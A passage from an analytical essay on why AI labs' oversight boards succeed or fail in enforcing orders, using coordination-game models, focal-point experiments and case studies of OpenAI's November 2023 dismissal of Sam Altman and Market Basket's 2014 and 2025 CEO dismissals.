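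Public statements also do little to weaken a body that people already think is powerless. If belief falls from 0.3 to 0.2, nobody changes sides, because nobody was going to back the order anyway. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 also changes nothing, because everyone is still willing to comply. In this model, downplaying a body's power does the most harm when the body would probably have won, but only narrowly.

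A body at 0.3 would struggle to recover. With b at 2, it would have to reduce the loss caused by a failed order from 6 to below about 0.86 before anyone backed it. It might do better to start with small orders that are easy to follow. Leeson and colleagues argue that people who gain from a little cooperation go on to build institutions that support more of it, and a board may gain standing in the same way if people follow its minor decisions.

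### When everyone knows something slightly different

The model so far doesn't explain where the starting belief of 0.8 comes from. If everybody knew the required share and each other's stakes, either outcome could sustain itself, and the payoffs would favour neither. Game theorists have tried to address this problem with "global games", in which each player has a slightly different estimate of some fact that the outcome depends on.

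Here that fact can be the required share, since nobody really knows how many researchers a lab can lose before its directors give in. Suppose each stakeholder has a private estimate of that share, and knows that everyone's estimate is slightly off. Anyone who thinks the order would need more than 100% of them refuses to back it. Someone whose estimate is just under 100% expects many others to have estimates above it, and so also refuses. That gives someone with a slightly lower estimate a reason to refuse, and so on. A similar chain starts at the other end, with people who back the order because they think it would hold without any help. The two chains meet at a single cutoff, however small the errors are, so only one equilibrium is left. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of this work, goes through the steps in a simple two-player investment game.

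The survey also gives a shortcut for finding the cutoff. A person whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff cannot tell whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower, so they treat every share of backers between 0 and 100% as equally likely. If the required share is 60%, they give the order a 40% chance of holding. In general, the chance is one minus the required share. With a break-even belief of 0.75, backing is worthwhile to them only if the required share is below 0.25, or more generally below b/(b + c).

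An order that needs 60% of the staff fails in this case, whatever anyone has said about the board. Cutting c to 2 raises the limit only to 0.5, and the order would hold only if c fell below about 1.33. When private information is very precise, only the stakes determine whether an order holds, so downplaying the board's power would be harmless. This is close to the view that bargaining leverage explains why orders hold.

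But people at a lab also share public information, including what its executives say in interviews. Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, work out when this matters, in a model of attacks on a currency or a bank. Attacking corresponds to backing the order, and the strength of the currency or bank to the required share. Their measure of information is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If an estimate is typically off by ten percentage points (0.1), its precision is 1/0.01, or 100. Several equilibria are possible if

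public precision / √(private precision) > √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

| Public precision | Private precision | Ratio | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | several, for some public estimates |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | one |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | several, for some public estimates |
| 100 | 2,500 | 2 | one |

In the third row, public and private estimates are both typically off by ten points. With errors of that size and the stakes used here, Angeletos and Werning's equation has several solutions when the public estimate of the required share is between about 12% and 69%. At 60%, there is one equilibrium in which the order almost certainly holds and another in which it almost certainly fails. If the company's leaders persuade everyone that the body is weaker than they thought, and the public estimate rises to 75%, the equilibrium in which the order holds disappears, leaving only the one in which it fails.

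Private estimates would have to be accurate to within about 2.5 points to rule out multiple equilibria when the public estimate is off by ten points. Engineers are unlikely to know with that precision how many of their colleagues' departures a board could withstand.

Even with a single equilibrium, a public statement can change whether an order holds. In the last row, private estimates are typically off by two percentage points. When the public estimate is 25%, the order holds if the true required share is below about 24%, but raising the public estimate to 60% lowers that threshold to about 3%. Public statements stop mattering only as private information becomes nearly perfect.

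Angeletos and Werning give another reason to doubt that a lab resembles the case with one equilibrium. In a crisis, people watch what others are doing. Before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, for example, the news media reported widely on falling bank deposits. If people can see a noisy signal of others' actions, better private information makes that signal more informative, because people's actions then follow the facts more closely. Very precise private information therefore brings back several equilibria. A running count of signatures on a staff letter would be such a signal, as would the lab's share price.

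Vagueness may itself discourage people from backing an oversight body. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) compares information that people know to be poor with information whose quality they cannot judge. With the second kind, more players choose whichever action has the same payoff regardless of what others do. In the worked model, that action is siding with the executive. So a company may make people reluctant to back its trust just by describing it as an evolving experiment and leaving everyone unsure what that means, even if it never calls the trust weak. This depends on siding with the executive being safe, which it isn't if the new leadership would punish it.

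### Why a public remark weighs more than a private one

A remark in a newspaper can carry more weight than the same remark in a corridor even if both are equally reliable. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show why with a large group of people who each choose a number. Each person wants to be close to an unknown true value, with weight 1 − r, and close to what the others choose, with weight r. Everyone sees one public signal, with precision α, and a private signal of their own, with precision β. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of

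α/(α + β).

Someone who also wants to match the others gives it

α/(α + β(1 − r)).

If the two signals are equally precise, the public signal's weight rises from 50% to 67% when r is 0.5 and to 83% when r is 0.8. Morris and Shin stress that giving it this extra weight isn't gullible, because other people have seen the public signal too, which makes it a better guide to what they will do.

Central bankers have learned to be careful about what they say for this reason. Morris and Shin note that these officials know a lot about their own intentions but may be no better than anyone else at judging the right level of share prices. Investors give great weight to their views on both. Similarly, a chief executive who says that the trust will never act is predicting someone else's behaviour. That prediction may be no better than a well-informed engineer's, but the chief executive can make it to the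 whole company at once.

Morris and Shin also argued that more precise public information can leave everybody worse off if people already have good private information. Svensson (2005) argues in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, that their model in fact favours transparency. This dispute is about whether more public information does good on balance, which is separate from the result that people put extra weight on public signals.

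In their earlier survey, Morris and Shin call the extra effect a "publicity multiplier". It is the ratio of a public signal's effect to the effect it would have if people used it only to learn the facts. In their investment example, where public and private signals agree and players are undecided, the multiplier is about 2 if both signals have a precision of 1, and about 4.7 if both have a precision of 4. The multiplier is largest just before a second equilibrium becomes possible. They also observe that a conference call with hundreds of investors moves a market more than the same briefing given to each investor separately.

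Some evidence for this comes from advertising. Morris and Shin describe work by Michael Chwe on why advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, cost so much per viewer. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences tend to sell things that people want more when others buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer. People don't want batteries more when others buy them, so battery sellers have less reason to pay extra for viewers who know that many others are watching.

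### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether a statement changes behaviour when nobody enforces it. In the focal-point experiment by McAdams and Nadler, 95 students played about nine rounds in pairs, with a new opponent each time. Each player chose whether to insist or yield. If both yielded, each got $1. If only one insisted, that player got $2 and the other got nothing. If both insisted, each lost $1. Before each round, most groups saw a message pointing to the outcome where one player insisted and the other yielded.

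Players who received no message made the choice one would have recommended 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. When a spinner picked the message in front of everyone, 65% complied. The rate was 74% when a student chosen by lot wrote the recommendation on a blackboard, and 76% when the student had instead won a quiz about a recent election. The difference between the two students was too small to distinguish from chance. So most of the effect did not depend on credentials, though the quiz winner had significantly more influence than the spinner. Messages worked about equally well whether they told a player to insist or to yield. Players also came to think it unfair when an opponent insisted against the spinner's advice, although they had seen that the advice was random.

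McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, asked 361 people to imagine a dispute with a stranger over who owned a cat. If both insisted on keeping it, a third person would give the cat to a shelter, which might destroy it. Police and courts would not get involved. When the story left the law unsettled, 44% of participants insisted. When participants read that the law favoured the other person, 27% did. In another version, insisting was the better choice whatever the other person did, so there was nothing to coordinate. In that version the statement about the law made almost no difference, with 66% insisting without it and 64% with it.

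In a second test, 92 law students faced a contract negotiation in which the two sides wanted different terms. When both sides preferred any deal to none, a legal default favouring the other side cut the share of students who insisted on their own terms from 72% to 42%. When each side preferred no deal to the other's terms, the share fell from 90% to 78%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The theory predicts the contrast between situations with and without a need to coordinate, but the contrast was statistically significant only in the contract test, not in the cat test (p = 0.12). Participants were also imagining what they would do. In the cat dispute, 97 people said they had chosen according to what was deserved, and they paid almost no attention to the law. Engineers who think a dismissal was unjust might similarly ignore the charter, even if they expect others to follow it.

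McAdams and Nadler also say that a law fails as a focal point when people don't know about it, when they understand it differently, or when some other outcome already stands out. A public statement that downplays an oversight body's power can create the last two conditions by making the charter's meaning less certain and giving people another outcome to expect, that the executive always stays.

None of these messages told players that the source of a recommendation was weak, so the experiments support the general mechanism better than they support any claim about downplaying. They also involved strangers. In a later essay, Nadler (2017) argues that law doesn't usually influence people in isolation, and that their group identity helps determine whether they comply. Researchers who have worked as a team under the same chief executive for eight years have a strong group identity, which may affect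 their compliance more than any rule does.

Staff can also talk to one another. In the experiments by Cason and Mui described above, leaders were less likely to take their subordinates' money when the subordinates could communicate. That suggests a statement from a lab's leaders need not determine how much power the oversight body has, if the people who would back the body can find each other.

### Four effects of downplaying

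When a company plays down its overseers, it may be doing any of four things, and they deserve different judgments.

A public statement that weakens belief in an oversight body's power may give people accurate information. Suppose the charter has a supermajority override, which lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the body's powers without its consent. An executive who mentions the rule in public is reporting a fact. Belief in the body ought to fall, and an engineer is better off learning of the rule before she risks her job than after. The harm comes from exaggeration, such as implying that shareholders could easily use an override that requires nearly all the votes.

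A statement may instead select an equilibrium by changing what each listener expects of the others. "Nobody expects the trust to use this power" could do this without telling anyone anything new about the law. The statement has to be public to have this effect, and it matters only where more than one outcome could sustain itself. An equally prominent statement to the contrary could undo the effect, at least if it came before anyone had acted on the first one.

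Once people act on what they have heard, their stakes change. An engineer who believes the chief executive is safe may accept most of her pay in shares that would lose value if the executive left. A supplier may build data centres on the same assumption. Someone who would have joined the lab because of its oversight body takes a job elsewhere. Suppose the engineer's gain from a successful order falls from 2 to 1, and her loss from a failed one rises from 6 to 9. The probability of success she needs to break even on backing the order then rises from 0.75 to 0.9. If the company retracts everything it said and her belief that the order will succeed recovers to 0.8, she still won't back it. This effect is probably the most serious of the four because it builds slowly and a correction does not reverse it.

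Public statements that downplay an oversight body's power may also discourage its members from using it. Members take a risk when they give an order, because they could lose their reputations and perhaps their seats if it fails. If they believe the statements, they may never give an order that the staff would in fact have followed, and their inaction will then seem to confirm the statements. Such statements may also affect who agrees to serve, since a seat that everyone calls ceremonial will appeal to people who want a ceremonial seat. Because an oversight body has few members, private pressure can also discourage them.

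Of the four effects, only the selecting effect depends entirely on shared expectations. If a company's remarks only informed people, or only discouraged the overseers, critics could be right to worry about a weak body but wrong about the cause.

### The case for talking power down

The need to raise money gives a company a respectable reason to play down its overseers' power. An AI lab spends billions before it earns much, and investors will ask what happens if the oversight body blocks the product they funded.

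A version of Myerson's game of rival claimants that includes investment supports this worry. One player can spend money to improve a prize, and a strong leader then decides who gets it. An unrestrained leader always takes the prize, so the other player invests nothing. Suppose the prize is worth 5 to the leader without investment and 30 after an investment of 10. An unrestrained leader gets 5, while a leader whom the investor can trust to pay back the 10 gets 20. Myerson concludes that even an absolute monarch may want to limit his own future authority. By the same reasoning, an oversight body that looks too strong might end up overseeing a lab with no money, and so have no influence on how anyone builds advanced AI.

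The comparison is imperfect because Myerson's leader wants the prize for himself, whereas the members of a trust usually gain nothing by blocking a product. Investors lose money either way, but they have less reason to distrust people who don't profit from the loss.

A rule that everyone understands solves the problem in Myerson's game by letting the leader take the prize only after paying a fair price. The equivalent for an oversight body would be a written list of the grounds on which it may act, perhaps with a limit on how long it can delay a product. Investors would then know what they risk, and the body would keep its authority within those limits. Vague reassurance, such as a remark that the body will probably never act, does not protect investors if the body does act. It also lowers the staff's confidence in any order the body might give, including one in an emergency that investors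 would want it to handle.

The size of the risk also matters. Suppose investors think there is a 2% chance that the body will make a decision that halves the company's value. That lowers the expected value of a $10 billion investment by 1%, or about $100 million, which gives investors a reason to ask for a lower price rather than refuse to invest. Downplaying the body's power is much easier to defend if investors would refuse at any price, or if a rival without overseers could use even a small advantage to get ahead.

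Anthropic has raised vast sums with a trust in place, so an oversight body doesn't deter all investors. But those investors may have accepted the trust as a real constraint, or they may have invested because they thought it would never use its power.

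## OpenAI in November 2023: a lawful dismissal reversed in five days

OpenAI's early investors had to guess how much power its nonprofit board really had. The board controlled the company they invested in, under a structure that OpenAI replaced in 2025. OpenAI had warned them that the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and had advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". "The board can fire me," Sam Altman, the chief executive, said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023. "I think that's important."

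OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Altman had publicized the board's power to fire him before the dismissal. If publicity were enough to make formal control work, the dismissal should have held.

### A right that everyone knew about

The board's legal position was very strong. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, and four of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including a 2019 internal memo that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as mergers, dissolution and changes of structure. GeekWire does not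 mention the choice of chief executive in its account of those rights. When the staff turned on the directors, they criticised the directors' judgement and methods but did not dispute their right to decide.

In practice, the board had looked less impressive to people at OpenAI. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT. Toner was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed", according to testimony Heath collected in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. In April 2023 Altman told the board that another director, Adam D'Angelo, should probably step down over a conflict of interest. By Toner's account, the conflict did not meet the test the directors had already agreed on. The board also tried to add an AI safety expert but got stuck, partly, she said, because Altman stalled.

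Everyone knew from Altman's remark that the board had a right to dismiss him, but not whether their colleagues would accept a dismissal. In a coordination game, what matters is what people expect their colleagues to do. Someone in the audience might even have taken his ease as a sign that he wasn't worried. Insiders had already learned to discount another of OpenAI's advertised limits, the cap on investors' profits. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining".

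### Friday to Tuesday

The directors prepared the dismissal in secret. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with him. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, using screenshots mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

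The directors won the vote because they kept it secret, but the secrecy also meant that nobody was ready to carry out the decision. They told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. She phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

For a few hours, the board's order seemed to be working. Woo, Gardizy and colleagues reported in *Interim OpenAI CEO* that Murati told a companywide meeting on Friday that the relationship with Microsoft was stable and that Microsoft's leaders had "utmost confidence" in OpenAI. Staff therefore had reason to think that OpenAI's most important partner would go along with the dismissal.

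They had much less information about why the board had acted. Its announcement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Meanwhile, according to McCauley's testimony in Piedmont Exedra, the directors heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." By Friday night Brockman, the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of others had promised Altman and Brockman they would follow.

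The directors could have explained the dismissal more fully. McCauley confirmed in her deposition six incidents that had counted against Altman, including a false claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. He had also told others, wrongly, that she wanted Toner off the board. The staff heard none of this while it could have made a difference. Nadella told the court in May 2026 that he "never got clarity" about what the lack of candour had been, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman testified that the board had given him little justification too, as Quartz (2026) reported. Hadfield and Weingast's point about shared standards applies here, because an engineer who might have thought that misleading the safety board deserved dismissal could not know that this was the charge, or that her colleagues knew it.

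The directors then weakened their order by negotiating over it. They were on a call with Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than 20 hours after dismissing him. Myerson's arbiter must avoid the same mistake, and Altman behaved like a claimant who expected another hearing. He later asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so sure of their decision.

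Over the same weekend, according to Sutskever, the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Microsoft's right to approve mergers would presumably have been another obstacle.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Her position was defensible, because the directors owed their loyalty to the charitable purpose that the company existed to serve. But if the directors wanted employees to expect one another to stay, her answer was very damaging. An employee who heard that the board could accept the end of the company had good reason to look for another job and to assume that everyone else was looking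 too. Toner also said that a company lawyer pressed her to resign at once or be in breach of her legal duties (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft was meanwhile preparing a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff. By 8:25 on Saturday evening, its lawyers had the papers ready to file when the state offices opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring the staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would be giving up. That averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though their actual stakes were far from equal.

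On Sunday the directors announced that they stood by their decision. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Microsoft also offered to match the pay of anyone who followed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). Nadella said in his deposition that he had not wanted this. He was afraid that the researchers would go to a competitor or start one. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

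Even then, Altman did not know how it would end. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." He offered to "just walk away" if that would help, and asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. Murati thought the letter wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

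The letter went out anyway. Its signatories threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed and apologised publicly. "Ilya signed our petition," Murati wrote to Scott on Monday morning, telling him that the directors were close to resigning. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures that day from a staff it put at 700. Within days, by Field's count, more than 750 people had signed, nearly all the staff.

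After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the board's four votes, because Altman and Brockman were no longer members. They could lawfully have kept Shear in charge even if much of the staff had left. No judge or shareholder forced them to reinstate Altman.

They spent Tuesday settling the terms, while Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for a new board. Nadella testified that he objected to two people, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported. An unredacted copy of the messages showed that Greene was the candidate who got a "strong, strong no" from Scott, according to another GeekWire report. So Microsoft helped to choose OpenAI's new board although it had no vote there. In return, the old board got Altman to accept an investigation and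 come back without a board seat, and D'Angelo kept his. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the deal "too risky" because Larry Summers, one of the new directors, might decide Altman's future.

### What the betting markets thought

Betting markets put the odds of Altman's return below 10% at their low point, according to a comment written during the crisis. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a rough probability. Altman returned within days, but anyone who now says the board never had a chance should explain why bettors disagreed at the time.

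That suggests the board's defeat was not obvious from the start. The traders knew that Altman was popular, that the staff owned valuable shares and that Microsoft supplied the computers. If those facts had been enough to decide the outcome, the price should have stayed high.

But traders could have put a low price on Altman's return and still expected the dismissal to be a disaster. Once Microsoft had offered him a job, he could have taken it, and most of the company could have gone with him. Traders also weren't the people who had to choose. An outsider with a few dollars at stake might have given the board a 90% chance of prevailing, while an engineer who could see her colleagues' messages gave it 30%.

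The price would be more useful if people had also traded on whether Altman would be at Microsoft by the end of the month and whether most of the staff would still be at OpenAI, but nobody seems to have done so. We can infer from the low point that informed strangers were unsure or wrong, but not what the staff believed.

### Would they have left whatever the others did?

Two explanations fit the result. The leverage explanation is that the staff had the power to ruin the company and would have used it whatever they expected of each other. The coordination explanation is that staff turned on the board because they came to expect their colleagues to do the same, and that they might have expected their colleagues not to if the first day had gone differently.

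The break-even belief helps to state the difference exactly. With b as an engineer's gain from backing an order that holds, c as her loss from backing one that fails, and d as her loss from opposing one that holds, it was

c/(b + c + d).

If b + d is positive, she would side with the board once she was confident enough that the dismissal would stand. If b + d is zero or less, she would do at least as well by siding with Altman, even if she were certain that the dismissal would stand. The leverage explanation therefore holds only if b + d is zero or less for most of the staff.

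Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. So a successful order might have cost an engineer money, which would make b negative. Microsoft's offer then removed most of what she would lose by leaving, which brings d close to zero.

In another made-up example, c is 6. Before the offer, b is −3 because of the share sale, and d is 4 because an engineer who quits gives up her unvested shares. She needs to be about 86% sure that the order will hold before she backs it. That is a lot, but a board that gave good reasons and had its interim chief executive's support might have convinced her. After the offer, d is zero and b + d is −3, so she won't back the order whatever the board does.

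If the real stakes were anything like this, both explanations are right, but about different days. On Friday the board was in a coordination game with bad odds, and by Monday it faced leverage that Microsoft had created over the weekend.

The best evidence against this reading is Scott's email about the "whole horde". On Friday night, those people promised to resign, before Microsoft had a subsidiary and two days before it made a public offer. Perhaps they would have left without another job offer. However, there is little risk in telling a popular boss that you'll follow him, especially if he may be back on Monday. Only a few had resigned by the end of Friday, and the others waited, as people do when they want to see how many will come with them.

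More than 500 people signed the letter at first, and about 250 more signed later. The later signers may have been following the earlier ones, but I would expect the same pattern if everyone had made up their mind on Friday and some were asleep when the letter circulated.

Reports of pressure to sign give a stronger reason to think the letter overstated how many employees would have left. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that longtime employees with a lot of equity had phoned others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, that some staff had felt pressured, and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. Employees who would have left anyway would not have needed those calls. The directors could not find out how many would go without letting the deadline pass. But pressure among colleagues is also how a coordination game moves from one outcome to another, because someone who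 doubts the cause will still sign if their absence from a list of 750 names would be noticed.

Doubters also had a reason to stay quiet afterwards. Under a non-disparagement clause, former employees could lose their vested shares for criticising OpenAI, which Fortune (2024) described as a key reason so few of them spoke up. The near-unanimous public record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that employees nearly all agreed.

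Murati's conduct is the strongest evidence for coordination. She had given Sutskever much of the material for his memo, and she testified years later that she stood by her criticisms of Altman. Her opinion of him hardly seems to have changed between Thursday and Monday, yet she went from the board's choice to replace him to the first name on the letter. The likely behaviour of everyone else had changed. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she testified OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Another reason she gave was that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

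Toner's account is harsher. She said Murati wanted the board to make the decision legitimate and did not see that her own support would have done so. Toner testified that Murati was watching which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", as Field reports. Toner lost her seat over the affair, so she has an interest in sharing the blame. Still, her description fits the texts, in which Murati relayed the board's position to Altman and hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

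Sutskever's reversal shows that the staff's threat to leave worked on a director, but it leaves open whether they would have carried it out alone. Asked why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He held about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, but testified that he had not been worried about losing them. Whether he feared for the company or for his shares, he was reacting to the threat that the staff would leave.

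### A different Friday

If the coordination explanation is even partly right, the board could probably have made the first day go better without any new legal power or more money. Murati could have told the two o'clock meeting that she had raised many of the concerns herself. The directors could have published three or four of the incidents that McCauley later listed, briefed Microsoft properly on Thursday, and refused to discuss Altman's return with anyone.

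The plan is flawed because each step depended on someone who might have refused. Murati may not have wanted to take responsibility for the decision in front of the staff. Microsoft might have warned Altman, who would then have had a night to win back a director. A board in this position has to choose between surprising its chief executive and preparing everyone else. Sutskever thought that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". But he also thought that Altman would have stopped a slower process.

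Microsoft's role is the hardest part of the story to imagine differently. Nadella wanted to keep the researchers working on models that Microsoft had the right to use, and he was afraid of losing them to Google or Musk. He would have had little reason to spend $25 billion on moving the staff if they had seemed settled on Friday evening, but a "whole horde" seemed ready to go. He made his offer because he expected them to leave, and the offer made them more likely to do so. In a message that Nadella (2023) published in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Altman said that when he decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, it was clearly the best path for him and the team.

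If the board had handled Friday better, it would probably have had a chance of winning, though no guarantee. The share sale would still have been in doubt, and Altman would still have been making calls. But the directors would have been fighting before Microsoft made it safe for staff to leave, when most employees had made promises without yet acting on them.

### People whom nobody can replace

In a 2023 article on "superstar" chief executives, the legal scholars Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel argue that a leader can have power over directors and investors because they believe nobody else could run the company as well. Such a leader doesn't need special voting rights. Altman, who fits this description, had none and said he wanted none, which made the board look more powerful than it was.

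The belief can mean two things. An executive may have a skill that the company can't buy elsewhere, so losing him does damage even if everyone else stays. Or the company may collapse without him only because everyone expects everyone else to leave. In November 2023 the executives who warned of destruction mostly meant the second, because they thought that without Altman the people who built the models would leave.

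OpenAI has since survived the loss of people who once seemed essential. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded a competing lab, and Murati left the same year. By May 2026 the for-profit arm was worth about $850 billion, according to WIRED. This is only indirect evidence of whether OpenAI could have managed without Altman, who raised the money and led the company throughout. But it suggests that the slogan staff posted during the crisis, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was truer of a mass departure than of any one person leaving.

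Yifat Aran and Elizabeth Pollman study the opposite case, in which founders lose their jobs despite having enough control to keep them. Travis Kalanick and his allies held most of the votes at Uber in June 2017, but he resigned within hours of receiving a letter from five large investors demanding that he do so. Adam Neumann had enough votes at WeWork to dismiss the entire board, but he stepped down in September 2019 after investors refused to buy the company's shares at anything near the price he wanted.

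Those founders had the formal control that Altman lacked, but both still lost their jobs. At WeWork, this was mostly because investors had leverage, since the company was running out of cash and only they could supply it. The cause at Uber is less clear. Months of scandal had convinced many people that the company would do better without Kalanick, and a joint letter from five investors showed him that they knew they agreed with each other. OpenAI's staff also sent a joint letter, this time to a board. At both Uber and OpenAI, the letter persuaded people with a legal right to stay that holding out would be worse than leaving.

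The difference is in what people believed about the executive. Kalanick's opponents could imagine Uber without him, while OpenAI's staff had only a weekend to imagine their company without Altman, under two replacements, one of whom was trying to bring him back. They also never had to carry out their threat, unlike the workers at the Market Basket grocery chain, who stopped work for weeks in 2014 to get their chief executive back.

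## Market Basket in 2014 and 2025: the same chief executive dismissed twice

OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman only once, so nobody can check how a better-prepared attempt would have gone. Market Basket, a chain of low-priced supermarkets in New England, is closer to a repeated test because its board dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014 and again in 2025. In 2014, staff and customers stayed away from the stores until the owners behind the dismissal sold their shares to his side of the family. In 2025, staff kept working, customers kept shopping, and Demoulas did not get his job back.

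Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, gives the fullest account of both disputes. Laster tried the second one as a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, and drew on eleven witnesses and nearly 500 exhibits. He found parts of Demoulas's testimony impossible to believe, so his account of the chief executive's motives is harsh.

Unlike an AI lab's overseers, Market Basket's boards in 2014 and 2025 had the support of the owners of most of the shares, but the 2014 dismissal still failed.

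### The summer of 2014

Greek immigrants started Market Basket about a century ago, and two branches of their family began fighting over it in court in 1990. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. He ran the stores very well and saw little use for directors. In 2012 he told them, "There's only one boss in the company."

His position depended on a relative whose support could give either branch of the family a majority. She switched to the branch of his cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas. Laster dates the switch to June 2014. WBUR's *Market Basket Employees Protest Labor Changes* (2014) dates it to July 2013, which would have given everyone at the company almost a year to think about what was coming.

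On 23 June 2014 the new board majority fired Demoulas for failing to give the directors information or meet with them. Two outsiders, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, replaced him as joint chief executives. Employees feared the new leaders would sell the chain or cut wages and benefits, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder*, and were protesting by 12 July. Seven top executives left. By the end of July workers at 61 of the 71 stores were in effect on strike, although they had no union, as Waging Nonviolence's *Non-union Market Basket workers bring a complicated victory for labor* (2014) reported.

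Very few workers were enough to stop the business. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, according to Boston 25 News. If there were 500 of them, they made up 2% of a workforce of 25,000, but the stores depended on their deliveries. Some customers stayed away in support, and others because there was nothing fresh to buy. Many suppliers stopped filling orders. With the stores empty, cashiers had much less reason to keep working than they'd had a week earlier.

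*What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (Kochan, 2014) described executives and store managers standing alongside clerks and warehouse workers for a month. WBUR (2014) explained that American labour law does not protect supervisors who walk off the job, so the company could fire them for it. A clerk who saw her manager on the picket line was watching someone take a bigger risk than her own, and she could stop worrying that this manager would punish her.

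Waging Nonviolence estimated that Market Basket was losing about $10 million a day. The company's usual revenue was $4.6 billion a year, or $12.6 million a day, so if the estimate refers to sales, they had fallen by roughly four fifths. Laster found that the losses nearly drove the company into bankruptcy.

Demoulas said he had nothing to do with any of this. But he had asked his top lieutenant, more than once, whether they could get the store managers to lock the doors if the other branch fired him. Laster compares him to Henry II, who never ordered his knights to kill Thomas Becket.

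On 23 July Demoulas offered to buy out his opponents, and two days later more than 10,000 workers rallied for him, according to Fortune (2014). In late August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5% for $1.6 billion, which Demoulas and his three sisters borrowed. He returned as chief executive after a six-week walkout. *Recovery Begins At Market Basket Stores* (Nilsen, 2014) reported that employees worked around the clock to restock the shelves, and that managers noticed many new customers among the old ones.

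### Would there be another walkout?

The purchase left Demoulas with 28.4% of the shares and each sister with 20.4%. A trust for the siblings' fourteen children held the rest. The sisters could outvote him if they agreed, but they didn't always agree. He called them "non-working shareholders" and kept them away from the business. In 2022, he told the board that one of his own children would succeed him.

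Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters put three outsiders on the five-member board: Steven Collins, an investor, Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, and Michael Keyes, who worked in real estate. By April 2024 Collins and Hachigian were considering what to do about Demoulas. Collins gave him an A for managing the business and a D for his handling of the family, communication and succession. One of Hachigian's options was to replace Demoulas soon. Hachigian noted that this risked serious disruption to the stores, but thought the risk would be greater if they waited.

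In August 2024 the board asked Demoulas for five things: budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million, presentations from his senior managers, a successor who was not one of his children, and no company celebration of the 2014 revolt. Five days later a large media campaign celebrated the revolt. CBS News' *Market Basket marks 10 years since unprecedented summer of employee protests* quoted the company describing a movement that "grew so big that it encompassed an entire region".

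Hachigian thought the publicity was good for sales but dangerous for the board. Most employees who had been there in 2014 presumably already remembered that year's events, but a public anniversary reminded them that everyone else remembered too, and that the company was proud of them.

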